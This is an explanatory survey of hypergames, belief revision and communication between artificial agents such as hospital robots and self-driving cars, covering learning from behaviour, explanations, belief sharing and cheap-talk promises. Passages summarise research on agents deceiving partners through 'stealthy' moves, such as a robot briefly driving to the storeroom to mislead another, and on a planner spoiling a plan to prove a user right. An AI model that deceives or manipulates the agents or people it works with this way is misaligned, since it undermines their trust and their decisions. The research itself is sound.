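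One example is a soap opera plot. Walter is married to Sue and is having an affair with her best friend, Mary, who asks him to choose between them. Walter refuses to leave Sue. He expects Mary to keep quiet because he thinks Sue would end the friendship if she found out. Mary, who knows Sue better, tells her about the affair and keeps her friend, while Walter loses both women. Walter understands what Mary wants, but he is wrong about Sue and wrong to think that Mary shares his view of her. The story has at most four moves (Mary asks, Walter answers, Mary tells, Sue reacts), so the analysis needs only a few levels.

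The hospital robots choose at the same time, so they cannot reason backward from a last move. Designers have to limit the number of levels of reasoning, and each further level requires much more computation. With two players, a hypergame contains 2 games at the first level, 4 at the second and 8 at the third. If each game has four possible versions, there are 4² = 16 possible hypergames at the first level, 4⁴ = 256 at the second and 4⁸ = 65,536 at the third. With three players, a single third-level hypergame contains 27 games.

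Trencsenyi and colleagues found 380 publications on hypergames and selected 49 that were suitable for modelling agents. Many of the practical systems used simplified, "flattened" models, which keep each player's own version of the game but leave out the full structure of beliefs about beliefs.

Such a simplification can help. If A had reasoned only that B was friendly and that friendly robots go to the bed, it would have gone there, and B would have joined it if it had reasoned the same way. Instead, A also considered what B believed, got that wrong, and so carried linen. Modelling another level of belief is useful only if the agent has good evidence about what its partner believes at that level.

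## What agents learn from each other's behaviour

An agent's most direct evidence about its partner is what the partner does. If robot A watched B let several empty lifts leave, A would have good reason to stop believing that B wants a ride. Changing beliefs in response to new information, including giving up old ones, is called belief revision. It works in this case because a robot that wants a ride behaves differently from one that doesn't, but in many deadlocks a friendly partner and a hostile one behave the same way.

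### When holding back reveals nothing

Suppose the two hospital robots choose between the bed and the linen every morning, with the same payoffs as before. A thinks B is friendly with probability 0.6. This morning, B carries linen. Bayes' rule gives the probability that A should now assign to B being friendly:

P(friendly | linen) = P(linen | friendly) × P(friendly) / P(linen)

A hostile B always carries linen. A friendly B that is afraid of waiting at the bed alone also carries linen. If A knows this, the result is

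(1 × 0.6) / (1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) = 0.6

A has learned nothing, and a hundred more mornings like this one would leave its estimate at 0.6.

Watching B can also make A's beliefs less accurate. Suppose A overlooks that a friendly B may be frightened, and assumes that a friendly robot goes to the bed nine times out of ten. Seeing B carry linen then lowers A's estimate of the probability that B is friendly to 0.06 / 0.46, or about 0.13, and a second morning lowers it to about 0.015. A is now almost certain that B is hostile, although B is friendly. A's mistake is in a higher-order belief, because it doesn't consider that B may have doubts about A.

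Under simpler learning rules, an agent counts its partner's actions and ignores the motives behind them. One such rule is fictitious play, reviewed in Fudenberg and Levine's *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009). The agent gives a starting weight to each action its partner might take, adds 1 to an action's weight each time the partner takes it, and uses each action's share of the total weight as its probability. If A starts with a weight of 4 for the bed and 1 for the linen, it thinks B is 80% likely to go to the bed. That is below the 7/8 threshold for A to go to the bed, so A carries linen. If B also carries linen for ten mornings, A's estimate falls to 4/15, or 27%. A now predicts B's actions more accurately, but its estimate is even further below the threshold.

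Counting a partner's past choices can also lead two agents to keep choosing the same option when they need to choose different ones. In an example that Fudenberg and Levine take from Fudenberg and Kreps, two players each get 1 point if they choose different options and 0 if they choose the same one. The players could be two robots that each pick one of two charging points every night. Each starts with a weight of 1 for its partner choosing the left point and √2, about 1.41, for the right. Each expects the other to go right, so both go left. Each then adds 1 to its weight for left, making the weights 2 and 1.41, so the next night both go right. They keep meeting at the same point every night, although each correctly believes that the other chooses left about half the time. Fudenberg and Levine report a proof by Benaïm and Hirsch that if players choose slightly at random, play in a game like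 this one settles close to one of the two outcomes in which they choose different options.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes in general terms the situations in which experience never corrects a false belief. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does the best it can given its beliefs about the others, and these beliefs are correct about everything that happens. They may be wrong about what would happen after a move that nobody makes, but the players never see anything that contradicts them, however often they repeat the game.

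Suppose B is friendly and would start going to the bed once it had seen A there, but A believes B would carry linen whatever A did. Both then carry linen every morning, and A's prediction is right every time. A is wrong only about what B would do after seeing A at the bed, and A never goes there. If enough mornings remain, A could do better against B's real strategy by going to the bed, so this is not a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A cannot discover this by carrying linen.

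According to *Preservation of Misperceptions*, a paper on hypergames, unexpected outcomes give agents a motive to improve their perceptions, by learning or by communicating. Two robots that expect each other to carry linen are never surprised, so they may not look for a mistake.

### When a trial is worth its cost

A could test its belief by going to the bed once. If B carries linen that morning, A gets 0 points instead of 7. If B is friendly and responds by going to the bed from then on, A gets 9 points instead of 7 in every later round. Let r be the probability that B is friendly and responds, and n the number of later rounds. On average, the trial pays if

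2n × r > 7

If r, the probability A assigns to a response, is 0.6, n must be more than 5.83, so the trial is worthwhile if at least six rounds follow it. If A were certain of a response, four later rounds would be enough. If r were only 0.1, it would take 36.

This calculation assumes that A values later points as much as present ones. If play had no fixed end and each round were worth only a fraction of the one before, that fraction would have to be above about 0.85 for the trial to be worthwhile at r = 0.6.

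The calculation also assumes that A goes back to carrying linen if B doesn't respond, so A loses the 7 points only once. A must therefore see B's response before it chooses again, for example because B drives over to the bed at the end of the first morning. If A can find out only by going to the bed a second time, it loses 14 points when B is hostile, and the trial is worthwhile only if there are at least nine later rounds.

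The trial is informative because it gives a friendly B a reason to behave differently from a hostile one. If a friendly B always responds and a hostile B never does, A can tell which it faces after one trial. If a friendly B has a one in four chance of not noticing, a failed trial lowers A's estimate that B is friendly from 0.6 to 0.15 / 0.55, or about 0.27, so A should become more doubtful but not certain that B is hostile.

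Robots need less confidence to attempt a trial when a failed attempt loses fewer points. If they could begin with a light trolley, so that going alone lost 1 point instead of 7 while a response brought the same later gain, a single later round would justify the attempt at r = 0.6. Google's car made a similar low-risk trial at the four-way stop when it inched forward and watched the other drivers.

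Either robot can run the trial, but each would prefer the other to do it, so both may wait. If the hospital pairs its robots at random every morning, the robot that runs the trial may not meet the same partner again for weeks, and most of the benefit then goes to other robots.

### Learning preferences from moves

Players in a hypergame usually have rankings of outcomes instead of probabilities, so they need another way to learn. Gharesifard and Cortés, in *Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information*, describe a rule called swap learning for two players who move in turn and see each other's moves. After each move by B, A does the following:

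1. It compares the outcome before the move with the outcome after it.
2. It assumes that B is rational and therefore prefers the second outcome.
3. If it had ranked the first outcome higher for B, it swaps the two in B's supposed ranking. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Suppose agent A stays where it is, while agent B can be in the lift, at the charger or in the storeroom. B likes the charger best and the lift least, but A thinks B likes the lift best. The last column shows how many of the three pairs of places A ranks in the wrong order for B.

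| | First | Second | Third | Wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's real ranking | Charger | Storeroom | Lift | |
| What A believes at first | Lift | Charger | Storeroom | 2 |
| After B moves from the lift to the storeroom | Storeroom | Charger | Lift | 1 |
| After B moves from the storeroom to the charger | Charger | Storeroom | Lift | 0 |

The first swap corrects two pairs but puts the charger and the storeroom in the wrong order, so a single swap can introduce a new error even though the total number of errors falls. *Evolution of the perception about the opponent in hypergames* (Gharesifard and Cortés, 2010) introduced a measure of the mismatch between a player's beliefs and the other's real preferences. Swap learning is guaranteed to reduce this mismatch if the players are rational.

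A may never learn B's whole ranking, though. If B had gone straight from the lift to the charger, A would have believed that B's order was charger, lift, storeroom. B would then have stayed at the charger, its favourite place, and A would not have learned that B prefers the storeroom to the lift.

*Learning of equilibria and misperceptions in hypergames with perfect observations*, by Gharesifard and Cortés, extends this kind of learning to beliefs about beliefs. It proves that repeated play converges to an equilibrium if all the players are rational, see every past outcome perfectly and update their beliefs with the extended method. But when both robots are carrying linen, they are already at an equilibrium, since neither improves its own result by moving first. No swaps occur if neither robot moves, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a deadlock will end.

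A robot using swap learning can draw the wrong lesson from a trial. Suppose both robots are friendly but each thinks the other is hostile. A goes to the bed alone. B wrongly concludes that A prefers waiting there alone to both carrying linen. B still believes that A would leave for the linen if B came to the bed, so B stays away. The trial works if only A is mistaken, because B then joins A, and A swaps the two outcomes it had in the wrong order, "only A goes" and "both go".

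The rule relies on the partner moving for its own immediate benefit, and a partner that knows this can exploit it. In *Stealthy strategies*, one player knows the other's beliefs and wants to change them. For example, B might want the lift but drive briefly to the storeroom so that A stops expecting B to use the lift. Gharesifard and Cortés work out exactly when a player can deceive the other with moves that fit the other's beliefs up to the last one.

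Learning from outcomes is more promising when agents have to keep acting. *Dynamic Hypergame for Task Assignment in Multi-platform Mobile Crowdsensing Under Incomplete Information* (2026) models competing platforms that assign data-collection tasks to mobile users. Each platform starts with its own idea of the others' preferences and reduces its misperceptions by observing the results of repeated rounds.

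### Learning payoffs from results

Varsos, Papamichail and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games*, study players who have the wrong payoff table and don't suspect it. Their procedure is more generous than swap learning because everybody hears the real payoffs of each outcome that occurs:

1. Each player finds an equilibrium of the game in its own table and plays its part.
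2. The players receive the payoffs of the real game, which become public.
3. Every player replaces the figures for that outcome in its table with the real ones.
4. They repeat this until there is nothing new to learn from what they play.

Varsos and colleagues prove that if the number of strategies is finite, the procedure ends after at most as many steps as there are outcomes, so two players with two options each need at most four. It always leads to at least one stable result, in which the players already know the real payoffs of everything they play.

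The players may still be wrong about everything else. Suppose both hospital robots are friendly, each has a table in which the other is hostile, and both carry linen. They learn that this outcome is worth 7 points to each, as their tables already showed, and the procedure ends at once. They never both go to the bed, which is the only outcome that would correct their false beliefs.

Experience tends to correct overly optimistic beliefs about a partner more reliably than overly pessimistic ones. Varsos and colleagues give an example with infinitely many options in which a player overrates every option by one point. The player tries the first option, is disappointed, moves on to the second, and continues like this forever, learning the true value of each option it tries. If it had underrated an option instead, it might never have tried it.

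### Accidents that look like hostility

Even an agent that acts may fail to do what it intended. A robot may run out of battery on its way to the bed, and its partner may see only that it didn't arrive.

An accidental refusal to cooperate can start a cycle of retaliation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. If two such players are cooperating and one refuses by accident, they take turns refusing until another accident interrupts them. One remedy, generous tit-for-tat, limits the damage by forgiving a fixed share of apparent refusals at random, but the player doesn't consider how likely each one is to have been an accident.

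Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built a simulated agent that considers that its partner may not have acted as intended. In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, a player has a probability ε of doing the opposite of what it intended. The agent knows ε and treats the partner's action as an imperfect clue to its hidden intention. It counts how the partner responds to each situation and uses the counts to predict the partner's next intention. When it chooses an action, it considers both the likely payoff and how much it would learn about the partner.

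Let p be the probability, before the agent sees the partner's move, that the partner intends to cooperate. If the partner appears to hold back, the probability that it meant to cooperate is

εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p))

The probability that a refusal was an accident is above one half exactly when p is greater than 1 − ε. After 500 rounds with a copy of themselves, agents facing 10% noise had learned p = 0.907, which gives a probability of 0.52, so an accident is slightly more likely than hostility. With 15% noise they had learned p = 0.761, which gives 0.36. For a given p, more noise makes a refusal more likely to be an accident, but it also lowers the trust that the agents build up.

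### Two agents that read each other's intentions

Mahadew and Shock compared this agent with a similar one that takes every action at face value. They ran each test 30 times for 5,000 rounds. The table shows how the agent that infers intentions performed when paired with a copy of itself.

| Noise | Learned probability that the partner keeps cooperating for one round | The same for five rounds | Rounds in which both actually cooperated |
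|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 0.79 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.61 | 60% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 0.26 | 25% |

At 5% noise, the agent cooperated more than the one that takes actions at face value. At 10% the two cooperated about equally, and at 15% the first agent did worse because its cooperation collapsed while the other's declined gradually.

Cooperation collapsed because an accident occasionally made one agent suspicious enough to retaliate on purpose. The other agent correctly recognised this as deliberate and retaliated too. Each then counted the other's real refusals and trusted it less, so the suspicion became correct even though it began as a mistake. The agents could usually tell accidents from hostility, so confusing the two does not explain the collapse. They plan five rounds ahead, and even at 15% noise, a partner that meant to cooperate in all five rounds would appear to hold back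 at most twice in 97% of cases, while a hostile partner would do so in only 3%.

Starting beliefs matter most near the point where cooperation collapses. At 15% noise, agents that began by expecting their partner to return cooperation cooperated in 71% of rounds, compared with 26% for agents with no particular expectation and 14% for agents that expected refusals. At 5% noise, all three kinds cooperated in at least 79% of rounds.

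Learning more slowly also helped, because agents that revise their picture of the partner often give a few accidents too much weight. In shorter runs at 5% noise, agents that revised their picture every 50 rounds cooperated 82% of the time, compared with 16% for those that revised it every five rounds.

The results were different with partners that follow a fixed rule. Cooperation with tit-for-tat didn't collapse suddenly, because tit-for-tat has no beliefs that an accident could damage. Mahadew and Shock report a consistent advantage for inferring intentions with this partner, but it looks small in the shorter runs they used to choose their settings. At 10% noise, the chosen versions of the two agents cooperated with tit-for-tat in 63% and 57% of rounds and earned the same average score, 2.57 points. The third partner, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last choice after a good result and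 changes it after a bad one. Both agents learned to exploit this partner when there was any noise, and the more forgiving agent took longer and scored slightly less.

The advantage largely disappeared in a stag hunt, the kind of game the hospital robots play, and there was no sudden collapse. Mahadew and Shock explain that a player who misjudges the partner's intention loses less when nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. But their stag hunt has the same payoffs as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues', so cooperating in it takes much less confidence than the hospital robots need. A few breakdowns might be enough to keep those robots away from the bed.

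The comparison also favours the agent that infers intentions, because Mahadew and Shock gave the exact noise rate only to that agent. A real robot would have to estimate how often its partner breaks down while also working out what its partner wants. Both agents assume that their partner's way of responding never changes, which is false when the partner is learning too. Mahadew and Shock suggest that an agent able to forget old evidence might recover its trust after a brief conflict, but they haven't tested this.

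## Correcting beliefs by exchanging information

An agent whose behaviour doesn't reveal what it wants could tell its partner directly. At the lift, A would learn more from B saying "I'm waiting for the nurse" than from watching B stand still for an hour. But a message can end a deadlock only if someone works out which of the many possible messages matters, and the receiver can fit that message into its beliefs. Most methods for doing this assume that the agents are honest and trust each other.

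### Four steps from observations to negotiation

In Damm and colleagues' method, a car that believes it is in conflict exchanges information with the other car in four steps. Whenever it learns something new, it checks again for a plan that works in all of its remaining possible worlds, and it stops once it has one. Their examples reuse the highway case, in which car A wants to change lane behind car B if B is fast, and ahead of B otherwise.

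| Step | What the cars disclose | What A can rule out | What kind of conflict this resolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Share observations | B reports that it is fast. | Worlds in which B is slow | A lacks a fact, or its sensors disagree. |
| 2. Share planned actions | B says that it won't slow down. | Worlds in which B slows down later | A doesn't know what B will do. |
| 3. Share goals | A says it wants B to stay fast, and B adopts this as a goal. | Worlds in which B slows down later | B can help A without giving up a goal. |
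| 4. Negotiate | The cars discuss which goals to give up. | Nothing | The cars can't find a way to achieve all their goals. |

Sharing observations helps when A's radar and lidar disagree about B's speed. B reports that it is fast, and A trusts this report more than its own sensors. A therefore rules out every possible world in which B is slow and plans to change lane after B has passed. In the example for planned actions, A already knows that B is fast, but B is still far enough away to brake hard. In the example for goals, B hasn't told A whether it will brake, so A asks B to respect its wishes instead. Unlike B's earlier messages, which changed only what A knew, B's agreement changes what B will do.

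If the cars have to negotiate, they choose the most valuable combination of goals they can achieve together. This is why A gave up its immediate lane change in the first highway example. Damm and colleagues think the values will have to reflect morality and the law, but they do not specify them.

The two robots in the corridor would need only the second step, because they already know all the facts and each other's goals. One of them just has to say "I'll keep right".

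### What the order achieves

The steps start with the least private information. Any car with a working radar could measure B's speed, so B gives away little by reporting it. B's plans for the next few seconds reveal more, and its goals more still. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a driver who admits to being in no hurry. A stops asking as soon as it has a plan, so B never has to reveal its goals if its speed is enough for A to form one.

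The order also helps to separate apparent conflicts from actual ones. Neither car changes its goals while they are sharing observations and planned actions. If A then finds a plan that achieves both cars' goals, and everything it believes about the situation is true, a joint solution existed all along and the conflict was only apparent. This is harder to judge once B has adopted one of A's goals, because B still achieves everything it wanted but has given up the freedom to slow down.

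However, two cars can reach the negotiation without being in actual conflict, for instance because B refused to answer. A might then give up a lane change it could have made if B had shared its speed.

### Finding the right question

A could ask B about hundreds of things, such as its destination, its tyres or the weather behind it. To find out which of them matter, A uses the source labels on its evidence. Suppose it wants to know why its early plan, to change lane ahead of B, fails in the worlds that fit the radar reading. It looks for a set of statements that can't all be true:

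- Radar: B is fast.
- B's goals: B keeps its speed.
- A's plan: A changes lane at the second step.
- A's goals: A doesn't change lane in the first three steps if B is fast throughout them.

The set is minimal, meaning that if A removes any one statement, the other three are consistent. A solver can find such a set by removing statements one at a time and putting a statement back only if the contradiction disappears without it. The solver would leave out the camera's report that the road is dry, so A has no reason to ask about the road.

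An agent can use the labels on the remaining statements to decide what to ask. The radar reading leads to "Are you really fast?", and B's supposed goal leads to "Will you keep your speed?" or "Would you slow down for me?" These questions belong to the first three steps, in that order.

A may need more than one answer, because each of its plans can fail for a different reason. Damm and colleagues describe only in general terms how A uses the reason for a failure to form a message. In their tests, they represented messages as extra constraints in the model, such as the constraint that B has announced it will slow down at the fourth step.

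### When the truth is no longer among the possible worlds

To prove that their procedure always ends, Damm and colleagues assume that messages only remove possible worlds. This works for the car with two disagreeing sensors because it kept the worlds that fit either reading, so the true one was still among them when B reported its speed.

Removing worlds doesn't work in the lift example, where B wants the next trip in every world that A considers possible. If B says "I don't want the lift" and A removes every world in which this is false, A has none left. In the usual logics of belief, an agent with no possible worlds believes everything, including both that B wants the lift and that B doesn't. A needs belief revision to bring back a world it had ruled out.

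The standard theory of belief revision is AGM, which takes its name from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It distinguishes three operations on a set of beliefs K:

- Expansion, K + φ, adds the belief φ and keeps everything else. In terms of possible worlds, it removes those in which φ is false.
- Contraction, K ÷ φ, gives up φ, which brings back some worlds in which φ is false.
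- Revision, K * φ, adds φ and gives up whatever has to go to keep the beliefs consistent.

Revision combines the other two. The agent first gives up the opposite of the new information and then adds the new information:

K * φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ

So A first stops believing that B wants the next trip, and then adds the belief that B doesn't want it. It is harder to decide what else to give up. Suppose A had inferred that B wanted the trip from a camera image of B at the door and a rule that whoever stands at the door wants the lift. A has to give up at least one of these, and logic doesn't determine which. If A gives up the rule, it concludes that B is waiting for something else. If it gives up the image, it concludes that nobody is at the door, and may drive into B. An agent therefore also needs to rank its beliefs, so that it gives up the least secure ones first.

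Source labels make this easier because they let A withdraw one item at a time, so the model of Damm and colleagues already contains some of what revision needs. Damm and colleagues also suggest that if messages could bring worlds back, the program could record the worlds it had examined to determine when to stop. A drawback of AGM for agents that talk to each other is that it requires them to accept every new piece of information, even from a liar.

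The proof also leaves out deadlocks in which each car waits for the other's reply. Damm and colleagues say a practical system would need time limits and monitoring. A fixed rule that one car, such as the one in front, communicates first would also prevent these deadlocks.

### Noticing that the partner is mistaken

Car A asks for information it lacks. In other cases, an agent has the information and must notice that its partner doesn't. In the lift case, when the robot stands at the door, B could help by realising that A has misunderstood it.

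In an example from *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020), Mary knows that the floor is wet and thinks Bob believes it isn't. She tells him that it has rained. Under the paper's definition, this explanation resolves the discrepancy if Mary believes that Bob no longer rules out a wet floor, even if he isn't certain that it is wet.

Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2022), in *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, apply this idea to plans. In their main example, Bob wants a medical kit. He thinks it is in room A, but Alice, a robot or virtual assistant, believes it is in room B. She proceeds as follows:

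1. She predicts Bob's plan, which is to go from the hall to room A and pick up the kit.
2. She works backwards from his goal to find what must be true at the start for the plan to succeed. Bob must be in the hall, and the kit must be in room A.
3. She compares her own beliefs about these conditions with what she thinks Bob believes. By her beliefs the plan will fail, and by his it will succeed.
4. She uses planning software to find the shortest series of actions after which she and Bob would agree about the plan.

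Alice can tell Bob that the kit isn't in room A. If she has a body, she can also carry the kit from room B to room A, which makes Bob's false belief true. In an example from the appendix to *Resolving Misconceptions*, Bob wants to tell one colleague a secret without another hearing it, and doesn't know that the door to the next room is open. Alice can either tell him or close the door.

Agents may need more than agreement about a plan. Once Bob knows that the kit isn't in room A, he and Alice agree that his plan will fail, but he still doesn't know where the kit is. Shvo and colleagues describe an even worse solution, in which a planning system that is meant to convince a doubtful user that its plan will work instead spoils the plan, making the user right. They rule this out by letting the designer specify whose belief should change. For a deadlock, the designer should probably also require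 that both agents end up with a plan that works.

### How well the method works

Shvo and colleagues tested the method on the medical kit problem, on a problem about sharing secrets, and on seven standard planning problems. Where Alice could both talk and act, she usually talked, since informing somebody typically takes one action and moving an object takes several. The table shows the average running time in seconds for four of the problems. At two levels of belief, Alice considers what Bob believes, and at three, she considers what Mary believes Bob believes.

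| Problem | Two levels | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical kits | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1,552 |
| Gripper | 1.3 | 4.5 | 573 |
| Depots | 20.9 | 37.4 | 4,028 |
| Logistics | 47.2 | 59.3 | Out of memory |

The number of agents rose along with the number of levels, from two to three to five, so the table doesn't separate their effects. But five levels would clearly be too slow for two cars on a motorway, and even two seconds may be too long.

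The researchers also recruited 40 people online and gave them false information about a supply tent. None chose the right place to look for a medical kit. A virtual assistant then told them where the tent was, and all 40 chose correctly. In a second scenario, they had to predict where a teammate would go. They planned to send the teammate a message, not knowing that the teammate's device was broken. At first 5% predicted correctly, but 95% did after the assistant told them the device was broken.

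The second result is more interesting because the assistant didn't mention where the teammate would go. People worked out that the message wouldn't arrive, so the teammate would keep the old belief. Still, the researchers had created each false belief a few minutes earlier with a single statement, and people had no reason to defend it. Somebody who has distrusted a partner for years may not change their mind so easily.

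The method also depends on Alice being right about Bob's beliefs, which is harder than it sounds. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tests whether AI models can work out what others believe. In one example, with five agents and 80 facts for each, the answer was right in 397 of 400 cases. All three errors concerned the same change, which three agents hadn't heard about but were assumed to know. An assistant that relied on this answer would have been right about over 99% of the beliefs, but wouldn't have told those three agents about the change, which was the one thing they needed to know.

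Other researchers have extended this work to teams that are already acting. Zhang and Williams (2023), in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs*, note that agents may follow different conventions, or that only some of them may know about a new constraint. Their algorithm lets an agent either adapt its actions to the others or communicate with them. According to *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025), there is no settled theory yet of what counts as an explanation when agents have different beliefs.

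### Judging in advance whether an explanation would be enough

Carmakers have to show that a car is safe before they sell it, so they need to know at the design stage whether they can rely on messages. Schwammberger and colleagues propose a method for this. They apply it to their example of a car, A, that might swerve into the lane of an oncoming car, B:

1. The engineers list ways to resolve the conflict. For example, A swerves and B moves to the right-hand side of its lane. They also decide how confident they must be that B will do this.
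2. They list the kinds of partner that A might meet, with the goals, beliefs and possible actions of each. B might be a car from the same manufacturer, a self-driving car with a certificate that it puts saving lives and being helpful first, an uncertified self-driving car, or a car with a human driver.
3. They estimate how each kind of partner would probably behave without an explanation, and pick out those with which the risk is too high. A certified car will try to make room but may react too late. An uncertified one may be speeding and ignore A.
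4. They add an ideal explanation to the model and estimate the risk again. If it is now tolerable, they go on to check whether a real car could give such an explanation. Otherwise they look for another safety measure.

An ideal explanation is honest and takes no time, and B can fit it into its beliefs without contradiction. If even this wouldn't make the situation safe, designing a real explanation is pointless. The ideal explanation works with a certified B, which wants to help and only lacked the information, but it may not work with an uncertified B, which may not care.

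Whether an explanation is enough can depend heavily on the mix of traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineers need B to make room in 95% of cases, and that with an explanation certified cars do so 99% of the time and uncertified cars 60% of the time. If A can't tell which kind it is facing, the explanation is enough only if at least about 90% of oncoming cars are certified.

The method's assumptions limit its usefulness for apparent conflicts. To keep the analysis simple, Schwammberger and colleagues assume that A's beliefs match the facts, and they don't discuss problems that arise from false beliefs. They also assume that the explanation doesn't contradict what B believes. But in their own example, B wrongly thinks that the edge of the road is slippery, so it needs an explanation that contradicts its belief. They had not yet implemented or tested the method, and suggested a user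 study in a simulator as a next step.

People need shorter explanations than cars do. If a cyclist is about to pull out in front of a car, Schwammberger and colleagues recommend "Don't merge!" rather than a sentence that includes the reason. The cyclist may then stop without learning that the car can't brake in time. In an emergency, changing what the partner does can be enough, even if its beliefs stay the same.

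### Passing on evidence instead of conclusions

Even honest agents can mislead each other if they exchange conclusions. Suppose two hospital robots, A and D, have heard the same rumour about a third robot, C, and each now thinks C is twice as likely to be hostile as friendly. They tell each other so, and each treats the other's opinion as independent evidence. Each multiplies its own odds of 2 to 1 by the other's and gets 4 to 1, although neither has learned anything new about C. Their next two exchanges raise the odds to 16 to 1 and then 256 to 1.

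| | Probability that C is hostile, if they exchange conclusions | If they exchange only new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before they talk | 67% | 67% |
| After one exchange | 80% | 67% |
| After two exchanges | 94% | 67% |
| After three exchanges | 99.6% | 67% |

This can turn a mild suspicion into a lasting deadlock. Suppose a friendly C would certainly respond if A went to the bed once as a trial. At first, the trial is worthwhile for A if at least 11 later mornings with C follow it. After two exchanges with D, A would need 60 mornings, and after three it would need 900.

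In general, let O be the odds that both agents start with, and let E_A and E_D be the factors by which each agent's own observations should change them. The right result is O × E_A × E_D. If the agents exchange conclusions, each multiplies (O × E_A) by (O × E_D) and gets

O² × E_A × E_D

so the starting belief counts twice.

Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) showed this effect in an early simulation in *Belief sharing*. Their agents moved around a network of places looking for an object, with a sensor that was right 80% of the time. In one run, two agents began with a slight belief that the object was in one of two places. These agents couldn't move, so they couldn't gather evidence about the rest of the network, but they grew more and more confident as they exchanged beliefs. In another run, four agents began with a strong false belief that the object was in a particular place. All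 four eventually went there and didn't see it, but the beliefs they received from the others outweighed what they had observed.

Both problems disappeared when the agents shared only their positions and observations. Each agent could then update its beliefs as if it had made the other's observation itself. To do this, an agent has to know how reliable the other's sensor is, which was easy in the simulation because all the sensors were the same.

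The practical benefit of exchanging evidence rather than conclusions is less certain. Çatal and colleagues also compared the two methods across all combinations of starting places and object locations. Agents that exchanged evidence found the object about as often as agents that exchanged conclusions, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate. Exchanging conclusions may therefore do serious harm only when the agents already share a mistake. But agents in a deadlock often share one, for example when both think cooperation is hopeless.

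Exchanging evidence doesn't prevent all double counting either. If A and D each pass on the rumour itself as evidence, they will again count it twice, because Çatal and colleagues' method treats the other agents as independent observers. Source labels like those in the highway model would solve this. If both robots labelled the rumour with the name of the technician who started it, they would know to count it only once.

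## When the partner's word is not believed

The methods for exchanging information assume that agents believe each other. Suppose both hospital robots are friendly, and B promises A that it will go to the bed. Even if B has never lied, A has a reason to doubt the promise, because B would have made it whether or not it intended to go.

### Aumann's argument

The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990, using the same payoffs as the hospital robots'. Even if B plans to carry linen, it does better if A goes to the bed (8 points instead of 7), so B gains by promising to be at the bed whatever it plans to do. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

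*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) reviews what messages can achieve when sending them does not directly affect payoffs. Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of such messages. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to do what they said.

| Message | Self-signalling | Self-committing |
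|---|---|---|
| "I'll keep right", between two robots in a corridor | Yes | Yes |
| "I'll go to the bed", between two friendly robots | No | Yes |
| "I'll cooperate", in a prisoner's dilemma | No | No |

Farrell and Rabin take Aumann's argument seriously but suspect that talking would still help in his game. If B expects A to believe its promise, it expects 9 points for keeping it and 8 for breaking it. B has a reason to break the promise only if it is less than 7/8 sure that A will come. Whether the promise is reliable therefore depends on whether B expects A to trust it, so a trusting pair and a doubting pair can both be right.

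Ignoring talk altogether is always consistent. If A pays no attention to what B says, B may as well talk at random, and A is then right to pay no attention. Farrell and Rabin think that people who share a language rarely behave like this. In their view, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

In a 1988 article, Farrell suggested that it matters whether a robot makes its promise before or after it chooses what to do. If it has already chosen the linen, a promise to go to the bed can only mislead its partner, but if it hasn't chosen yet, the promise may make it safe for the robot to go to the bed.

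### Experiments with promises

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested Aumann's argument with 160 people at the University of Manchester. In one game, each player got 1,000 points if both cooperated and 700 if both held back. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 900. As with the hospital robots, cooperating was the better choice only if a player was more than 7/8 sure that the partner would cooperate too. In a comparison game, holding back earned 800 points whatever the partner did, so a player who planned to hold back gained nothing by misleading the partner. Both players in a pair typed what they intended to do, and then chose.

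In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) ran a similar test in Barcelona, but only one player in each pair sent a written message. He used three sets of payoffs, one of which was Aumann's multiplied by ten. The table shows how often both players cooperated.

| Study | Situation | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Holding back pays 800 whatever the partner does | 2% | 70% |
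| Clark and colleagues | A player who holds back gains if the partner cooperates | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | The same, with the message sent before the choice | 16% | 86% |
| Charness | The same, with the message sent after the choice | 16% | 38% |

The Manchester results support Aumann. In the game where his argument applies, people who said they would cooperate did so only 45% of the time, compared with 87% in the other game. Messages also raised the share of mismatched rounds, in which one player cooperated alone or was left with an unreliable partner, from 27% to 47%.

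In Barcelona, when players promised to cooperate before choosing, 94% kept their word. Charness repeated his test with the Manchester payoffs and both players cooperated in 84% of rounds, so the payoffs don't explain the difference between the cities. He suggests that two messages sent at once may be harder to interpret, that people may trust handwriting more than typing, or that the two groups of students may have expected different things of each other. Nobody has established which explanation is right, but the results show that a promise can work even when the speaker would have made it anyway.

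Farrell was also right that it matters whether senders choose before or after writing, although a purely logical player has no obvious reason to care. When senders had to choose first, two of the six groups almost always cooperated, two soon stopped almost entirely, and two remained mixed.

Every player in these experiments knew the others' payoffs, so players had to guess what their partner would do but not whether their partner was hostile.

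### A partner that gains by deceiving

Suppose a hostile B now gets 10 points if it carries linen while A waits at the bed, and 9 if both go to the bed. It still gets 7 if both carry linen and 0 if it goes there alone. Its best choice is always the linen, as for the earlier hostile robots, but it has more to gain from misleading A. If B insists on 10 points and A wants 9, the two are in actual conflict, because each could reach its goal with the other's help but they can't both reach their goals.

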